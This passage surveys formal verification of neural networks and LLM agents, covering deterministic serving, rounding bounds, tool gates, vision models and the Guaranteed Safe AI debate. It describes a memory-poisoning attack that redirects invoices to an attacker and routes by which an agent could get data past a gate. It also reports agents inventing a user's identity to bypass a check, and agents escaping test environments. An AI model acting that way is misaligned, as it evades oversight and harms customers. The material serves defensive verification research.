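Vosti, a serving program, has a machine-checked proof whose main inductive invariant is that every stored key and value equals what the model would compute from scratch for the same prefix. A separate tool proves that each kernel performs the same operations in the same order for a given request, whatever else is in the batch. Vosti has about 14,000 lines of code and 65,000 lines of proof, which a computer checks in under a minute. It passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, though it is slower than the standard modes.

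The proof covers one fixed model, GPU type and software configuration, and it relies on the compiler and the hardware. It also doesn't show that the scores are correct because, as Qin and colleagues point out, a program that always returned zeros would be deterministic too.

### Which claims survive small errors

If rounding changes each token's score by at most η, then under plain sampling at temperature 1 it changes each token's probability by a factor of at most e^(2η). It changes the probability of any set of n-token replies by a factor of at most e^(2ηn).

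A probability bound with enough margin still holds despite rounding error. In the example by Yuan and colleagues, at least one score must have moved by about 0.06. For the chatbot asked for a favour, BEAVER found a probability of at least 0.25 that a two-token reply agrees. With η = 0.06, the factor is e^0.24, or about 1.27, so the probability is still at least 0.19. The prompt is therefore still labelled "risky", since the label requires only a probability above 0.1.

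For longer replies, the proven bound must be further below the claimed one. For 32 tokens the factor is about 47, so a proven upper bound of 0.001 would still support a claim of "below 0.05", but a bound of 0.01 would not. For 500 tokens the factor is about 10²⁶, which makes the argument useless. The typical effect is probably far smaller, because this worst case assumes that every error pushes in the same direction, and 0.06 comes from a point where two runs diverged. But the result would be a proof only if η were a proven limit, and none of the methods above can supply one for a large language model.

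Claims about exact greedy outputs have no such margin unless the top score leads by more than 2η at every step, because rounding error at a single near-tie can change the output. A prompt that makes a model produce a forbidden sentence on the tester's computer may not do so on the server, and a sentence that the tester found unreachable may appear there. The argument that greedy text repeats forever once a full context window recurs also fails if the scores can change between the two occurrences.

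Truncated sampling has the same weakness at its cutoff. With top-k sampling at k = 50, a small rounding error can swap the 50th and 51st tokens and make a string reachable that would be unreachable without the error. Under plain sampling, every string stays reachable despite rounding as long as no probability underflows to zero.

Deterministic serving makes exact claims meaningful again, provided the tester uses the operator's serving program, hardware and settings. A check of a single prompt then doesn't need scores that match the ideal network's, because it tests the function users get. If the operator changes the GPU type or the number format, the tester has to run the check again.

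## Tools, memory and unobserved surroundings

With deterministic serving, the same prefix always gives the same token probabilities. In deployment, though, a larger program builds the prefix and acts on the model's output. People call such a system an agent when the model can choose actions, such as opening a file or sending a message.

An agent might, for example, read a customer's mail and run code. Each session starts with a system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. The program adds the customer's request, any documents a search has retrieved, and notes saved from earlier sessions. To act, the model writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format. The program carries out the request and appends the result to the prefix.

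The prefix is only one part of the state. Two runs with the same prefix can go differently if the next message in the mailbox is different. The state can also change while the model writes nothing, because new mail arrives, a script the agent started is still running, or the operator switches to a newer model. The new mail can contain any text and may come from a stranger.

Stored memory also lengthens the time horizon that a verifier has to cover. Suppose an attacker's message tells the agent to note that a customer's invoices now go to a new address. The agent saves the note and does nothing else. A week later, in another session, it reads the note and sends the invoices to the attacker. A verifier that checks each session separately, always starting with an empty memory, finds nothing wrong. To catch the attack, it has to check both sessions as one run or start from every memory state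 that an earlier session could leave.

Some of the mail may come from other companies' agents, whose states then matter too. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and notes that checking each agent separately misses failures that arise between agents, such as collusion.

### Who can observe what

Suppose one company trains the model and runs the agent. An outside auditor gets its documents, its logs and a test copy of the system. A customer uses the agent through an API, a programming interface that accepts requests and returns replies. Access differs between companies, but it might look like this:

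| Part of the state | Developer | Auditor | API user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and activations | yes | no | no |
| Next-token probabilities | yes | on the test copy | no |
| System prompt and list of tools | yes | yes | no |
| Text the model has read and written | yes | from logs | own requests and final replies |
| Stored memory | yes | from logs | whatever the service displays |
| Customer's full mailbox | only what the agent opens | no | yes |
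| Files and running code | yes | from logs | in part |
| Model version and decoding rule | yes | for the test copy | perhaps a version name |
| Other requests on the server | yes, if recorded | no | no |
| Senders' plans and other companies' agents | no | no | no |

The developer can observe the most, but only the customer can read the whole mailbox, and none of the parties in the table knows what a stranger will send tomorrow. The auditor's test copy may also differ from the deployed system. It probably has a lighter load, and the developer may have updated the live model since making the copy.

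### What hidden probabilities rule out

LLMChecker, Bounded Continuation Analysis and BEAVER all multiply next-token probabilities along a path. A customer who sees only text can't calculate the probability of a reply or the total probability of the unexplored replies, and so can't use any of these three methods. Gradient-based searches need the weights, and several of the rare-event methods need the activations.

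Partial access can be enough to compute a bound. If the service returns the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens, a tester can build the tree from those and count the rest as unresolved mass. The service must also let the tester fix the beginning of the model's reply, because otherwise the tester can't examine what follows an unlikely first word. If the service hides the reasoning that the model writes before its answer, the tester doesn't know the prefix.

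The customer can still estimate the risk of a leak by running the system many times. After 1,000 runs without a leak, the customer can be 95 per cent confident that the probability of a leak in each run is below 0.3 per cent, provided the runs are independent and all test the same system. Stored memory can make one run depend on another, and an update during the test would mix results from two models.

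*Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025) argues that verifying a language model before deployment is impractical because its internal reasoning is opaque, and recommends monitoring its outputs while it runs. A monitor checks only the current run, so it can stop a violation but can't prove that violations are unreachable.

### A gate between the model and its tools

A verifier can assume the worst case for parts of the state that nobody can observe. For the mail agent, this means allowing every message to contain any text. Even this kind of analysis can be undecidable for groups of agents that each see only part of the state, but it is manageable for a single agent behind a simple program.

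Plain sampling can produce any string, including any tool call, so a proof that the agent never takes some action must rely on the surrounding program or on a decoding rule that removes tokens.

Suppose an agent must send nothing outside the company after opening a confidential file. The developer puts a gate between the model and its tools. The gate stores one bit, which starts at 0 and changes to 1 when the agent opens a confidential file. While the bit is 1, the gate refuses to send outside messages. A model checker has only a few states to search, and it can let the network request any tool at any time, so the proof holds for every prompt, incoming message and set of weights.

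The proof covers only what the agent sends through the mail tool within a single session. If the agent can run code with internet access, a script can send the file without calling the mail tool, so the developer has to block that route as well. The agent can also copy the confidential text into its notes and send them out in the next session, which starts with the bit at 0. The gate follows its rule in both sessions, but the file still leaves the company. To prevent this, the developer has to store the bit with the notes.

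The gate also needs a correct list of the ways the agent can affect the outside world. In 2026, some AI agents escaped their developers' test environments, so the developers' assumptions about the agents' surroundings were wrong.

### Replacing a camera with a statistical model

Worst-case assumptions are often too pessimistic. A controller that steers by camera will crash if every image can be misleading, so a verifier needs some model of what the camera produces. The earlier control loops didn't need one because their networks received the measured state directly.

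One solution replaces the camera and the network that interprets its images with a table of error rates. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) does this for an aircraft that taxis along a runway. The network estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. The researchers ran the network on 11,108 test images and counted how often each true position led to each estimate. They needed no access to the weights or the camera. This table, a confusion matrix, supplies the probabilities for a Markov chain that models the whole loop.

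Suppose the network misjudges 20 of 1,000 images taken from the centre line, and a single mistake sends the aircraft off the runway. At an error rate of 2 per cent, the chance of leaving the runway within ten steps is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true error rate runs from about 1.2 to 3.1 per cent, so the chance of leaving the runway could be anywhere from 12 to 27 per cent.

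*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) puts such intervals into the model itself. A probabilistic model checker then finds the worst result over all rates within the intervals. This guarantees, with a stated confidence in the data, that the probability of a safe run is at least a stated amount.

The main example is a simulated car that has to build up speed to climb a hill. A vision network estimates the car's position, while its velocity is known exactly. The method divides position and velocity into about 1,000 cells and sorts the network's errors into 11 classes. The published algorithm widens its intervals to allow for the 11 classes within a cell, but not for the number of cells. The stated confidence therefore seems to apply to each cell separately rather than to the whole model.

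These error rates come from one environment, but the car may later drive in another. Peper and colleagues therefore collect data in the new environment and calculate, for each cell, the probability that the new error rates fall within the old intervals. They take the median of these probabilities because cells with little data would otherwise dominate the result. But the median can be high even if almost half the cells fit poorly, and the car can crash in any of them. Their theorem about new environments covers only the most conservative summary, not the median.

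Error tables can also understate the risk when errors come in runs. Suppose the aircraft leaves the runway only after three wrong estimates in a row. If 2 per cent of estimates are wrong and the errors are independent, the probability that the next three are all wrong is 0.02³, or 0.000008. If every error comes from a low sun that stays in view, the probability is about 0.02, which is 2,500 times as high. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) builds a separate table for each environmental condition, because a single table for all of them gave very imprecise results.

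### Generating the images instead

The taxiing benchmark in the verification competition keeps the real vision network and replaces only the camera with an image generator. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) uses a generator that produces exactly one image per state. This makes the loop easier to analyse but leaves out changes in light or weather.

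Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, give their image generator a few inputs that represent physical quantities such as lighting. Each input has a stated range, so a proof covers conditions that can be described. Earlier generators took random noise as input, and a range of noise values doesn't correspond to any particular weather. The new generator reproduced unseen images more faithfully than the earlier ones, with as little as one 130th of the parameters.

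The verifier divides the starting states into cells. It first simulates many runs from each cell to look for failures, then tries to prove the remaining cells safe by computing forwards from the starting states and backwards from the unsafe states. On an emergency braking benchmark with an older image generator, the best previous tool left 38 per cent of the state space unresolved, and this procedure resolved all of it. On the colour version, which nobody had verified before, it resolved over 80 per cent using the new generator. Resolved cells include those where the verifier found a crash, so these figures are not the share of safe states.

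As with the taxiing benchmark, the guarantee holds for the real system only to the extent that the generator reproduces real images accurately. Akinwande and colleagues measured this on images held back from training. Their test shows how similar the generated images are to real ones, but doesn't prove that the controller would react to both in the same way.

### Checking agent programs

Most formal work on language-model agents resembles the gate more than the camera model. AgentProof, one of the systems that Dantas and colleagues review, checks the diagram of an agent's workflow before deployment. Of 18 workflows, 27 per cent had structural defects and 55 per cent broke a rule about human approval. The check takes less than a second for diagrams with up to 5,000 nodes. If a workflow passes, no run that follows the diagram can break the rule, whatever the model writes. But AgentProof needs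 a complete diagram in advance, and many agents decide their next step as they go.

Agent-C enforces rules about the order of tool calls while the model is generating them. The developer writes the rules, such as "check the customer's identity before opening the account". When the model is about to write a call that breaks a rule, a logical solver steers it to a permitted one. According to Dantas and colleagues, this raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7 to 100 per cent and the share of useful results from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), which introduced the system, also reports no harmful outcomes on its benchmarks. A program that enforces the rules it is scored on should achieve perfect compliance. The gain in usefulness is more informative, because it shows that the rules didn't prevent the agent from doing its job.

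VeriGuard, from Google, proves that a policy program meets its specification, then uses that program to monitor the agent. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Basagiannis and colleagues (2026) test monitoring offline on recorded tool calls from two agent benchmarks. Their rules can refer to times and to where data came from.

Other monitors estimate what the agent will do next. *ProbGuard* (2025) learns a Markov chain from recorded runs and calculates the chance of reaching an unsafe state from the current one. In driving tests it gave no false alarms and warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds in advance. It also reduced household agents' unsafe behaviour by 65 per cent. Its predictions depend on future runs resembling the recorded ones, and an attacker's message can easily make them differ.

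One tool, presented in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025), does check the network's own decisions. The user describes a task in PRISM's language. The tool turns the starting state into a prompt, asks the language model for an action, and adds the states that the action can lead to. It repeats this for each new state until it finds no more, and Storm then computes the probability that the property holds. This is feasible because each prompt contains only the current state of a small task, with no history and no text from third parties. The result assumes that the deployed model gives the same answer to the same prompt, but rounding differences can change the answer.

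| System | What it checks | What it assumes about the network |
|---|---|---|
| AgentProof | the workflow diagram | nothing |
| VeriGuard | the policy program | nothing, if every action passes through the monitor |
| Agent-C | the order of tool calls | nothing, if the rules cover every tool |
| ProbGuard | a chain learned from runs | it behaves as it did in the recorded runs |
| Memoryless checker | the model's choice in each reachable state | it repeats its answers |

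### Safe steps and finished tasks

Blocking unsafe actions doesn't ensure that an agent finishes its task safely. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of customer-service agents in which a monitor stopped up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. After a refusal, they tried other ways to proceed, for instance by inventing a user's identity to get past a check. These results come from a single study, and Agent-C's were much better, perhaps because it offers a permitted action instead of only refusing.

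Rules often depend on uncertain judgements. Suppose an agent must not send personal data outside the company. One classifier gives a 10 per cent probability that a file contains personal data, and another gives a 10 per cent probability that the recipient is an outsider. If the two are independent, the probability of a violation is 1 per cent. But if files containing personal data mostly go to outsiders, it could be as high as 10 per cent. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) computes bounds on this probability that hold however the uncertain facts are related, and warns that assuming independence can severely underestimate the risk when an agent chains several tools. The bounds can still be wrong if the classifiers' probabilities are inaccurate.

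Someone also has to write the rules in a formal language. Language models can help, but the rules they write may be well-formed and still have the wrong meaning. On one benchmark for translating planning tasks, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, produced valid code 96.1 per cent of the time but code with the right meaning only 24.8 per cent of the time. The best specially trained model reached 34.2 per cent. Newer models probably do better, but such errors are still dangerous because the verifier will report a proof of the wrong rule.

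### Proofs about ordinary software

Proofs about conventional programs now take much less work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs concern 239 test programs that call these libraries. Each proof establishes that a program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, on every input under 64 megabytes. The work took a few weeks, during which Claude also fixed some bugs. The kernel of the proof assistant Rocq, a small, separate program, checked the proofs.

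The number of possible inputs of this size has about 154 million digits and far exceeds the number of prompts that fit in most context windows, so a huge input space doesn't by itself make a proof impossible. A prover can state invariants about the loops and data structures in conventional programs, but nobody knows how to find comparable invariants for a large network. The requirement was also easy to define, since existing tests specified what counted as a failure.

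These proofs represent the surroundings with a mathematical model of one type of processor (RISC-V), the Linux operating system and a fixed amount of memory, with only one thread running. EconoTimes notes that the proofs don't rule out other bugs in the libraries. A library that returns the wrong answer without crashing would pass.

Similar methods work on the software around a language model. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss a case in which Claude translated the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, into formal languages and produced 16 sets of bug fixes. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but stress that a checked proof covers only its own formal model and specification. Proofs about compiled code avoid part of this problem because they don't rely on a separate description of the program that might differ from what runs.

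The specification can be wrong even when experts write it. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, used AI agents to audit a benchmark for verified programming and found arguably wrong reference specifications in 80 of its 161 entries. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the field but adds that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things and that verified systems can still have bugs.

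### The dispute over guaranteed safety

Some researchers want proofs to cover advanced AI systems as a whole. In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed building such systems so that they provably meet requirements set by people. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a small example in which his group trained a network to add numbers, automatically extracted a Python program from it, and proved that the program adds all numbers correctly. As with C-RASP, the proof covers the program, not the network. Tegmark also argues that general AI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, as medicines without them are.

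*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a more general framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification within the world model. The gate fits this framework, and its world model has a few states. To verify the claim "the agent's messages harm nobody", the world model would also have to cover the people who read them.

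Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that no such model is available, because physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. He argues that even with such rules, a prover could hardly get accurate enough data about the starting conditions. Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that some of the proposals would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

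Martinez Suñe replied to Dickson that the framework doesn't require a zero failure rate. The specification can allow a small probability of harm, as PCTL does. That answers the complaint about certainty, but the probability still has to come from a model of the surroundings. In Peper and colleagues' work, the calculated risk for a single simulated car applied to a new environment only if the error rates stayed within the measured intervals.

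Another reply is that the world model needn't be exact, as long as it allows everything that can happen. Sound abstraction works this way, which is why the gate's proof doesn't require a theory of what people write in their mail. But a model can allow so much that nothing useful is provable. A critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defense of the framework by one of its coauthors, asked how anyone would construct a sound model of human psychology, or specify that an AI system won't exploit it. This seems to be the strongest objection, because a persuasive message does its harm through a permitted channel.

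Supporters have also appealed to Gödel's completeness theorem, which shows that every statement that follows from a set of axioms has a proof. But the proof may be too long to find or write down, and the theorem doesn't supply axioms that describe the world correctly.

The two sides are closer on software. In the same discussion, one commenter called the hope of verifying non-trivial safety properties "risible", while another thought most of the plan immature but defended using AI to secure software. Hatfield-Dodds also welcomes verified tools, though not as a substitute for work on AI safety. The proofs of October 2026 strengthen the case for the software part of the plan, since supporters had expected AI to make proofs easy to produce. Dickson's objection still stands, because a processor's rules are exactly specified and "does not crash" is a requirement that a computer can test.
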